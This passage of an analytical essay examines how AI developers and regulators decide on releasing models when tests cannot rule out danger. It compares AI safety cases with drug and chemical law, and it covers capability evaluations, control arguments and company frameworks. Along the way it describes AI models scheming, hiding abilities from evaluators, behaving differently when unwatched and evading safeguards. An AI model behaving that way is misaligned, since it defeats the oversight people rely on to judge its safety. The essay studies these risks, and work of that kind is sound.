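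Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that a language model makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main outcome, but it uses much more of the data.

The interval makes it unlikely that these models tripled a beginner's chance of success at a typical task, which is useful to know because some people had feared a much larger effect. But it doesn't exclude a doubling, or even the 2.15-fold increase the trial was designed to detect. It also doesn't show that the models made no difference. In the same analysis, the probability of at least some benefit was about 86%.

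Whether the trial counts as evidence of safety depends on how much help would be too much. It would support release if the limit were a factor of three, but would leave the question open if the limit were a factor of one and a half. A non-inferiority test would have required someone to choose that limit in advance.

The details also suggest some benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers divided the work into. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish with more time, and an attacker wouldn't be limited to eight weeks. However, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

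The trial provides little evidence about more skilled users. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to a model never gave it a picture of their work. The trial also left out some steps a real attacker would have to take, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory.

The trial's biggest limitation is that developers have since released much stronger models. Most of it ran on models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what happens when someone builds further tools around a model.

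The trial tested one of the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart had listed, the link between proxy tasks and the real tasks they stand in for. Leading models already outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet they gave beginners only modest help with lab work. The written tests made the models look more dangerous than they were. That kind of error need not undermine an inability argument, which fails only when a model does badly on the proxy but could still do the harm.

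### When models start to pass

If causing a harm requires the ability to do a proxy task, a model's failure at that task is evidence that it is too weak to cause the harm. Passing shows only that the model has overcome one obstacle to causing it. A pass therefore doesn't establish that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

The developer can respond with harder proxy tasks, such as a laboratory trial instead of a written exam, or a long attack on a realistic computer network instead of a capture-the-flag exercise. But each replacement is slower, more expensive and closer to the dangerous activity itself. Relying on harder tasks also leaves a smaller margin of safety. A model that fails an easy task may be far from able to do harm, but if it passes everything except the hardest task, a small error in elicitation could be the only reason it failed that one.

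Clymer and colleagues judge that these tests can be strong evidence but extend poorly to more powerful systems. They are confident that GPT-2, an early language model, couldn't cause a catastrophe, but a system that could do half of the mental work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

Customers also want some of these abilities. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case pointed out that situational awareness, and some of the skills that make up stealth, make a model more useful. The company is therefore working to create abilities that its safety argument depends on the model lacking.

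### How long a null result lasts

An evaluation that finds no dangerous capability applies only to the model the evaluators tested, with the tools they gave it. Fine-tuning after release can change the model, and new scaffolding can make even an unchanged model more capable. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that a model that keeps learning in use might become able to help with a biological weapon after hundreds of conversations with biology professors, even if it couldn't at first.

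This matters less for an online service, because the developer can keep testing it and switch it off if a new technique makes the model dangerous. If the developer has published the weights, the original argument has to cover everything people may do to the model later.

Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer could specify when a safety case expires. In their example, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training using up to 10% of the original training's computing power. If either the improvement or the training exceeds these limits, the developer has to write a new safety case.

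How long a null result holds depends on the margin of safety and on how fast that margin shrinks. Suppose a harmful task would take a skilled person eight times as long as the longest tasks a developer's models can reliably do, and the length of the tasks they can do doubles every four months as the developer releases new models. Three doublings would close the gap, so the developer could rely on the result for at most a year when judging its next models. The capabilities of a single model with fixed weights should change more slowly, unless someone finds a much better way to use it.

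This calculation requires a trustworthy measurement. The two readings for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ only in how cheating is scored, are at least a factor of 24 apart. At one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress. The calculation also assumes steady growth, but Barnett and Thiergart pointed out that an ability might appear suddenly.

A null result may also not hold in a different setting. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagine a company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. To argue that this is safe, the company would need to include the developer's safety case for the model in its own safety case. Barrett and colleagues found that developers don't currently provide these. A customer may therefore know that the model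 did badly on some tests, but not whether that result still holds once the model can edit the software of a machine that could injure someone.

### What else a safety case can use

When a developer can no longer argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, it can argue that monitoring and other safeguards stop the model from doing the harm it could do if unrestricted. This is called a control argument. Testers check it by trying to get around the safeguards as an attacker or the model itself would. The argument also relies on keeping the model's weights secure, since anyone who steals them can run the model without the safeguards.

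In a trustworthiness argument, the developer shows that the model behaves as intended over a wide range of situations, and so wouldn't do serious harm even if it could. This argument is much weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested, or if it may encounter rare inputs that the tests never included. Clymer and colleagues also describe a deference argument, in which a credible AI adviser vouches for the system, but the developer would first have to show that the adviser is trustworthy.

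Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, show how such arguments fit together. They divide the probability that a model causes an unacceptable outcome by scheming into three parts:

P(it can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(the outcome follows, if it does)

Suppose the three probabilities are 10%, 20% and 5%. Their product is 0.1%. If a later model is certainly able to scheme, the first probability rises to 100% and the product to 1%. To get back to 0.1%, the developer would have to cut the product of the other two tenfold, through better training or better safeguards.

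The numbers are invented, and Balesni and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate the real ones well. The formula also makes the task look easier than it is, because a model that is better at scheming is probably also better at getting around safeguards, so the third figure is likely to rise with the first. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought the science behind the second figure was too immature for it to be a main argument for safety.

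Arguing about each risk separately can also leave gaps. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found it unclear whether the case covered a person misusing a model that is itself scheming. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) draws on established safety engineering for an example case that covers both deceptive models and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

In aviation and nuclear power, inspectors also look at how a company designs and checks its products, as well as at the finished product. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends the same for AI, arguing that tests of a system's outward behaviour can't by themselves justify a decision with such high stakes. Evidence about the organisation can show whether the people who ran the tests had the time and independence to find an unwelcome answer, though it can't show that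 a model is weak.

It also matters whether the person who approves the release understands the argument. A company in a hurry can now have an AI system write much of a safety case, which may be coherent even if nobody has thought it through. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker show she can explain the argument, predict what would follow from a change, and say what she doesn't understand. They have designed tests for this, but nobody has taken them yet.

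## Who must prove safety before a drug, a chemical or an AI system is released

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but most AI law does not. Legislators have tried both approaches with medicines and industrial chemicals, so we can see some of the results.

### Reasons for giving one side the burden

One reason to give a side the burden of proof is that mistakes in its favour are worse than mistakes against it. Chief Justice Burger gave this reason in *Addington* for requiring strong proof from the state. A company has no right to sell a particular product comparable to a person's right to liberty. If it has to hold a model back, it loses revenue and the public loses the model's benefits. The public's loss can be serious, because people may die waiting for a useful drug or for a model that could have helped to find one. But if a mistaken release could start an epidemic,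 it may be thousands of times worse than a needless delay. If it is 10,000 times worse, then under the cost formula, holding the model back is better whenever the chance of disaster is above roughly 0.01%, though few people would lock up a patient on such a small chance of harm.

It also makes sense to give the burden to whoever can produce the evidence. The English prisoners who couldn't get onto their courses had to prove something they could prove only with the prison service's help. A developer has the model, the training records and the staff who made both, and it can run a test a million times on identical copies. Outsiders have much less, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the companies' testing and safety practices as often highly opaque, which leaves the checking largely to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire.

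This argument is weaker when nobody has the evidence. No developer knows how often its tests would miss a model that was hiding an ability. Placing the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to pay for research on the question, but until that research succeeds, the burden only determines which side loses the release decision.

The probability of danger before any testing matters too. If nearly all new products of some kind are harmless, testing every one costs a great deal for each danger found. A new AI model hasn't done anything yet, unlike an insanity acquittee, who has normally committed a criminal act. Its predecessors may have a good record, but that is limited evidence of its safety if the developer built it to do things they couldn't.

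There is no agreed starting probability for AI. Wasil and colleagues (2024) report in *Affirmative safety* that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10–25%. His estimate covers all AI systems together. If a 10% chance were spread evenly over a thousand releases, each would carry a chance of about one in 10,000, but the real risk would presumably be concentrated in a few of the most capable models.

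The burden of proof should also depend on whether a release can be undone. Releasing a patient conditionally or offering a model through an online service leaves room to correct a mistake, though not to undo harm already done. Nobody can recall published model weights. Withholding a model is much easier to reverse than detaining a patient, because the company can release the model a year later but nobody can give back ten years spent in a locked ward.

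These grounds mostly favour a detained person over a developer. Louisiana made Terry Foucha prove that he wasn't dangerous, although he had a right to liberty, he depended largely on court-appointed and hospital doctors for his evidence, and the state could have released him on conditions. None of this applies to a company that wants to publish the weights of a very capable model. Only the starting probability of danger may favour the company, because Foucha had committed an armed burglary.

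### Drugs

American drug law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Nobody may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Under section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code (2020), the agency must refuse approval if the manufacturer's tests show that the drug is unsafe, or if they "do not show that such drug is safe" when people use it as the label proposes. It must also refuse if the manufacturer left out tests that were reasonably applicable, or if there is too little information to decide.

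A drug with inconclusive trials stays off the market. Similarly, the federal rule for insanity acquittees keeps a patient confined when the evidence of safety is inconclusive. But a drug company can run a bigger trial, while a patient can't easily produce better evidence from inside a hospital.

A drug can count as safe even if it causes some harm. The statute requires the FDA to use a structured framework for weighing benefits against risks, and doctors use cancer drugs that would be unacceptable as headache pills. The manufacturer doesn't have to prove that rare harms never happen, which a trial of a few thousand patients couldn't show.

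The default is different for clinical trials. A trial may begin 30 days after the manufacturer submits its preclinical results, including animal tests, unless the FDA stops it. To do so, the agency must find that the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants or have another ground in its regulations. A drug can never go on sale just because the agency has not objected. The different default for trials seems sensible because a trial exposes a limited number of people, normally with their consent and under medical supervision, and produces the evidence needed for the later decision on sale. Conditional release of a patient similarly limits the risk and provides evidence for a later decision.

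After approval, the FDA has to initiate a withdrawal, but it still doesn't have to prove danger. It must withdraw a drug if new evidence, taken together with the old, means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe. The Secretary of Health can suspend approval at once if there is an imminent hazard to public health. The same approach applies to whether a drug works. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *USV Pharmaceutical v. Weinberger* that the maker of drugs containing citrus bioflavonoid submitted no adequate studies of their effectiveness, and the agency withdrew its approvals.

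Making manufacturers prove that a drug is safe delays its release. Britain authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the United States did, and critics complain that the FDA has kept useful medicines from patients for far longer than that. The victims of an approved drug are usually easier to identify than the people who die waiting for one. The agency therefore has the same reason as a hospital doctor to be too cautious, and putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer doesn't correct for this.

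### Chemicals under the 1976 act

*The Lautenberg Chemical Safety Act of 2016* (Watnick, 2019) opens with a quotation about whether we should assume a substance is safe until it causes harm, "or vice versa". For forty years American law mostly assumed it was safe. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and could start production if the EPA didn't act in that time.

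The EPA could order tests of a chemical only if it found that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies would produce a lot of it and there might be substantial exposure. The agency therefore often needed some evidence of risk before it could order tests to determine whether a chemical was risky.

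The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results of the Toxic Substances Control Act in *Chemical Regulation* (2005). About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. By 2005, the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of them (about 0.3%). An earlier GAO audit, *Toxic Substances* (1990), found that 14 years after the act passed, the EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals and hadn't finished assessing them.

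More than 700 new chemicals were arriving each year. The EPA estimated that most notices from companies contained no test data and that only about 15% contained data on health or safety. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and could take more than a year.

Companies also had a reason not to test their products, as manufacturers can when the regulator has the burden of proof. They had to give the EPA any test data they possessed and report information that pointed to a substantial risk. A company that ran no tests had no data to submit, and it could begin production if the EPA did not act.

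To fill the gap, the EPA used computer models that compared each new chemical with similar molecules already tested. Its officials believed, from limited studies, that the models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger, but conceded that nobody had validated their overall accuracy for regulatory purposes. In a 2001 industry study of certain polymers, the predictions were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for the growth of algae. A "low concern" result meant only that a test of uncertain sensitivity had not detected a danger, and the agency dropped most new chemicals from further review after an initial screening.

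The EPA also struggled to restrict chemicals already on the market. According to GAO, it had issued rules to control only five of them by 2009. In 1989 it tried to phase out most uses of asbestos, which causes lung cancer, but a federal appeals court threw out the rule two years later because it was not based on "substantial evidence". The European Union and a number of other countries largely banned asbestos. The EPA's failure shows that what a regulator has to prove can matter as much as whether it has the burden of proof. Nobody seriously doubted that asbestos was dangerous, but the EPA also had to consider the benefits of each use and choose the least burdensome restriction that would give adequate protection.

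These figures show that the absence of demonstrated danger meant very little under the 1976 rule, because hardly anyone had looked for danger. They don't show how many of the untested chemicals were harmful, and most may have been safe. Catching up was slow. In 2013 GAO reported that a rule requiring tests could take three to five years to finalise, and that companies then needed another two years or more to test. The EPA had chosen 83 existing chemicals for risk assessment, and at its pace then it would need at least ten years to finish them.

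### The 2016 reform and the European rule

Congress amended the act in 2016, partly because of long-standing concern that the EPA couldn't get the information it needed, as Bowers explains in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. The U.S. Code now requires the agency to make a decision about every new chemical that isn't exempt. If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must act against that risk. If it finds that such a risk isn't likely, the company may begin production. If it has too little information to judge, it must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect people and the environment.

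If the EPA misses its deadline, it normally has to refund the company's fee, but the company still can't start production. Under the old rule, the company could start if the agency hadn't acted by the deadline. Congress reversed that default but put a lighter burden on chemical companies than on drug manufacturers. A chemical company normally has to submit only the information it has or can reasonably obtain, and an EPA order can allow limited production while the company gathers more data.

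There are exemptions for smaller risks. EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists one for chemicals that a company makes in quantities of up to 10,000 kilograms a year. The agency still reviews these chemicals, and some persistent or toxic kinds don't qualify.

The new rule has produced complaints about delay. Bergeson & Campbell's *GAO Report Finds Workforce Planning Gaps Contributed to EPA’s Missed TSCA Deadlines* (2023) summarises an audit that found poor staffing plans were partly responsible. The same law firm argued in Bloomberg Environment that the EPA had held up greener new chemicals and so kept older, often less sustainable ones on the market for longer. The firm works for the chemical industry, but its argument is fair. If people will otherwise use something worse, the harm from that older product is part of the harm of holding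 back the new one.

Ten years after the reform, people still disagree about how sure the EPA has to be. Engler told a Senate committee on behalf of an industry coalition that the act doesn't clearly distinguish a chemical that is "not likely" to present a risk from one that "may present" a risk (*Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, 2026). The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion draft of legislation to modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would add a standard of proof. The EPA could find that a new chemical presents an unreasonable risk only if it also found that the risk was "more likely than not" to occur.

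This would create the problem Vars found in the sex offender laws, because the definition of an unreasonable risk already includes a probability. A chemical with a 30% chance of causing thousands of cancers would seem to fail the new test, although most people would call that risk unreasonable. Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026) describes Republicans and Democrats as sharply divided over the draft. In June 2026, committees in both chambers had drafts but were still at the discussion stage, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026).

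The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, has a rule called "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must first register it and submit data about its properties, with more data for larger quantities. The rule also covers substances that were already on sale when it took effect, with deadlines that ran until 2018. Registration isn't a finding of safety, and the authorities don't approve each substance before sale. But a company can't gain by staying ignorant, because it can't sell the substance without the data. This addresses the worst feature of the 1976 act without requiring proof that tens of thousands of substances are safe.

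### AI law

The EU AI Act also starts with a presumption. As Kierans and colleagues explain, it imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which depends on a model having "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can rebut this by arguing that its model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risk despite its size, and the European Commission can accept or reject the argument.

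The computing power used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, since developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. But the developer knows the figure before running any tests, and a model can't lower it by deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. Computing power is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models need scrutiny, though it would be a poor way to decide whether they are safe.

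The presumption doesn't keep a model off the market. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later, but the law doesn't require it to approve one first. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to a burden of proof. Companies that sign it agree to set criteria for which systemic risks they will accept and to use them to decide whether to go ahead, but each company proposes its own criteria.

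California came close to a stricter rule in 2024. Clymer and colleagues describe a bill under which developers would provide a "positive safety determination" that a model lacks hazardous capabilities. Its sponsors later softened it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, issue a report when they release a new model, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The law doesn't require developers to persuade anyone that a model is safe.

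| Rule | What the company has to do | What happens if neither danger nor safety has been shown |
|---|---|---|
| US drug law, sale | Show that the drug is safe and effective | The drug stays off the market |
| US drug law, trials | Submit preclinical results | The trial begins after 30 days unless the FDA stops it |
| US chemicals act, 1976–2016 | Give 90 days' notice | Production begins unless the EPA acts |
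| US chemicals act since 2016 | Give notice and wait for a decision | Production waits, or begins under restrictions |
| REACH | Register and submit data | Sale is allowed once the data are in |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Evaluate the model and reduce risks | Release goes ahead, and the Commission can intervene later |
| California's SB 53 | Publish its safety framework and reports | Release goes ahead |

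Where no law requires approval, people who are harmed can still sue. Kierans and colleagues argue that this gives voluntary safety standards some legal force, because American courts ask what precautions were reasonable, not just what was common. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo, even though most tugs didn't carry one.

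Lawsuits leave the burden with the injured, who usually have to prove what a company did wrong from records that the company holds. Lawsuits also work badly for the largest harms, because a company that can't pay for a catastrophe has less reason to prevent one than the size of the harm would suggest. The United States limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the available insurance, but Kierans and colleagues point out that the limit doesn't reduce the damage an accident can do.

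### Affirmative safety

Several researchers want AI developers to have to prove safety, as drug manufacturers do. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) propose prohibiting development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer gives affirmative evidence of safety. They object to company policies that rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, because these let developers continue until somebody finds a danger. Some evaluators have accepted a similar rule for release, which lets a company go ahead unless the evaluators find something wrong. This puts the burden of proof on a small outside team with limited time and access.

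Wasil and colleagues propose that a regulator choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and that the developer have to show that its model stays below those limits. Evidence could come from the model's behaviour, its internal workings and the way it was trained. In one proposed test, a developer would receive perhaps 100 models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, some of which have learned to ignore instructions when nobody seems to be watching. It would have to identify those models using only tools for examining a model's internals. A regulator could also ask about the company's protection against theft, attitude to safety and emergency plans.

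Wasil and colleagues give illustrative risk limits of one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These figures need work because they do not specify a time period. A limit of one in 100,000 per month allows about twelve times as much risk as the same limit per year.

Under the cost formula, withholding a model at a one in 100,000 chance of disaster makes sense only if the disaster would be about 100,000 times as bad as withholding the model needlessly. If a needless delay costs the public $1 billion, the disaster would have to cost about $100 trillion, close to a year of the world's economic output. An engineered pandemic could plausibly be that bad, and human extinction would be far worse. A cyberattack on one country probably wouldn't be, yet the example limit for national security risks from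 cyberattacks is also one in 100,000.

### Would the rule amount to a ban?

The most common objection is that nobody can prove an AI system safe, so a law that requires proof would amount to a ban. Supporters reply that they want evidence that meets a stated standard, not mathematical certainty. Drug manufacturers run specified kinds of trials, and the FDA decides whether the results are good enough for the proposed use, without requiring proof that the drug will never kill anyone.

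This reply deals with the word "proof", but it doesn't show that developers could meet the proposed standard. By the rule of three, showing a risk below one in 100,000 from experience alone takes about 300,000 trials without a disaster. Nuclear regulators can demand that a reactor core suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years because engineers can estimate this risk from the known failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody knows how to do that for a large neural network. Wasil and colleagues themselves wrote in 2024 that research on models' internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that there were few formal guarantees for leading models. The objection seems correct for the most capable systems at the limits they suggest, at least until the science improves.

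Poor evidence about AI doesn't justify a lower standard of proof because, as with Burger's argument about psychiatrists in *Addington*, it doesn't make a mistake less harmful. Anyone who wants an easier standard for AI has to argue that delay is very harmful or that disaster is unlikely to begin with, and either argument can be made. Miotti and Wasil would accept the delay, since they want development above the threshold to stop unless the developer has the evidence.

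Another worry is that the rule could lead developers to file thousands of pages that prove little, or that prove something too narrow to matter, such as that a model never uses a particular slur. Only large companies could afford to do this. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting smaller models, as the EPA exempts some chemicals made in small quantities, and by letting the regulator reject evidence from inadequate tests, as the FDA can. But the regulator needs staff who can recognize a weak argument, and the EPA's missed deadlines suggest that governments may not hire enough of them.

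Critics also say that a burden of proof holds back careful developers and lets reckless ones take their place. Drug law has less of this problem because a foreign manufacturer needs approval before it can sell to American patients, whereas model weights published in any country can reach users anywhere. The objection is serious if a rival is close behind, would release a similar model anyway and would take fewer precautions. It is much weaker if every developer in a large market faces the same rule, or if the careful company is well ahead. Reckless rivals reduce the benefit of holding a particular model back, but they don't show that the model is safe.

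The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that a dangerous model exists inside the company before anyone decides whether to release it, so somebody could steal it, or leak it as happened with Meta's LLaMA. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this risk. This is one reason to apply some burden of proof before training, although the developer has the least evidence then, because there is no model to test. The burden could increase in stages, as it does in drug law, where a company needs only modest evidence for a small supervised trial and much more before it sells to everyone.

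*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that affirmative safety could encourage developers to release models in phases. A company could begin with a few vetted users and close monitoring, then use what it learns to argue for wider access. A regulator could stop the process at any phase and wouldn't need anything like one-in-100,000 certainty at the start, provided that the early users couldn't cause a catastrophe. Publishing the weights skips these phases, so it should require much stronger evidence beforehand.

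## What AI developers decide when tests cannot rule out danger

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so the largest developers decide whether to release one using rules they wrote themselves. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these documents explain how companies will test for severe risks and respond to them with better security, limits on deployment and internal accountability.

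Most frameworks depend on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. The developer tests whether a new model has reached a threshold, checks the safeguards, and asks senior people to approve the result. The tests are often inconclusive. For example, a model may answer biology questions well enough to worry the evaluators, although nobody has shown that it could help anyone make a weapon. The developer's decision then depends on whether the framework requires proof that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't.

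### Which way doubt counts

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could create unprecedented new ones. The main rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the Critical level, the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

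The word "reach" suggests that the rule applies only once someone has established that the model has crossed the threshold. If so, doubt would favour release. In practice, OpenAI acted before this was established in its decisions about ChatGPT agent and Astra.

The phrase "sufficiently minimized" is a bigger problem. The blogger ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". This seems right, because OpenAI has put the burden of proof on itself without choosing a standard of proof, so its leaders are free to accept weak evidence or require strong evidence.

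Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached such a level can go on general release only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case for it. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to release the model, but only after the company decides that the model has reached the level.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". Since October 2024, Anthropic had required its staff to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough away, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. If they couldn't make that case, the model needed stronger safeguards, even if nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

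### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had also pledged not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, justifies the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

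The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations put the burden of proof on developers, who should make "a strong argument" that, for example, their systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

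Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model. Such a model either could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or comes with a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, and Anthropic must match their precautions as far as it can judge them.

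So the commitment depends on evidence about other companies, which Anthropic expects to lack in many cases. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody else is close. If clear evidence again means 75%, the first commitment doesn't apply, and Anthropic doesn't have to make the strong argument, however worrying its own model is. Doubt about the model still counts towards caution, but Anthropic has no obligation to act on it when it is this unsure about the competition.

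Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, as it clarified in an April update (Anthropic, 2026). It also commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve it.

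GovAI, a research organisation, concluded that on balance it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. It added that the effect of the change will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was less forgiving, recalling that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Both seem right, since a pledge that a company will abandon under pressure doesn't protect anyone, but people who relied on this pledge now have less reason to rely on another.

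### Danger not ruled out, so the company adds safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It had not established that the model could seriously help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The protections include classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. They also include rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

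In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm. By December, the company was planning as though every new model might reach High in cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*).

Astra, an OpenAI model still in development, was a test of the same approach at the next level up. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said the company "cannot rule out" that the model had Critical cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target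 given only a general goal.

OpenAI had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company now believed the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it, starting with selected customers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, which appears on the company's *Safety* page.

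### "Cannot rule out" and the doctor in *Foucha*

OpenAI's August statement about Astra has the same form as Dr. Ritter's refusal to certify that Terry Foucha would be safe. Neither OpenAI nor Ritter claimed there was danger, and both left the decision-maker with a doubt that somebody had to resolve. But OpenAI's statement was better evidence than Ritter's.

OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, below the Critical threshold, so its refusal to do so for Astra marked a change in the evidence. A careful doctor might refuse to vouch for almost any patient for fear of blame, but a company that can't vouch for its model has to pay for safeguards and may lose sales, which gives it a reason not to admit doubt. The admission may also be good advertising, since customers want capable models, but the cost of the pauses suggests this wasn't the main motive.

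Ritter's doubt sent Foucha back to hospital indefinitely, whereas OpenAI responded to its doubt by running more tests, which produced an answer in 25 days. The company then released the model with restrictions, much as Foucha's hospital panel had wanted to release him on probation with drug tests.

This third option also changes the arithmetic of the release decision. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, and L the expected harm if it does and the company releases it unprotected. Safeguards cost S and prevent a share e of the harm. Withholding the model costs W. The expected costs are:

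release without safeguards: p × L

release with safeguards: S + p × (1 − e) × L

withhold: W

Adding safeguards is better than releasing without them if p > S / (e × L). Withholding is better than releasing with safeguards if p > (W − S) / ((1 − e) × L). Suppose the harm is 1,000, withholding costs 50 and the safeguards cost 5, all in the same unit:

| Share of harm the safeguards prevent | Add safeguards if the probability of danger is above | Withhold if it is above |
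|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 9% |
| 90% | about 0.6% | 45% |
| 99% | about 0.5% | Never |

The figures are invented, but they suggest that a company can sensibly add safeguards when it cannot rule out danger, without waiting for proof, because the threshold for adding them is very low in every row. They also suggest that the threshold for withholding a model depends almost entirely on how well the safeguards work. If the safeguards prevent 99% of the harm, a company can reasonably release a model even when it is certain the model is dangerous. If they prevent only half, it should withhold the model at a 10% chance of danger.

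OpenAI's decision to release Astra after calling it Critical therefore depends on how well the safeguards work. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" doesn't specify how well they must work. Their effectiveness, like a test's sensitivity, is difficult to measure because testers can count the attacks the safeguards stopped, but not the ones the testers didn't think of.

### Threshold judged not crossed, so the company releases

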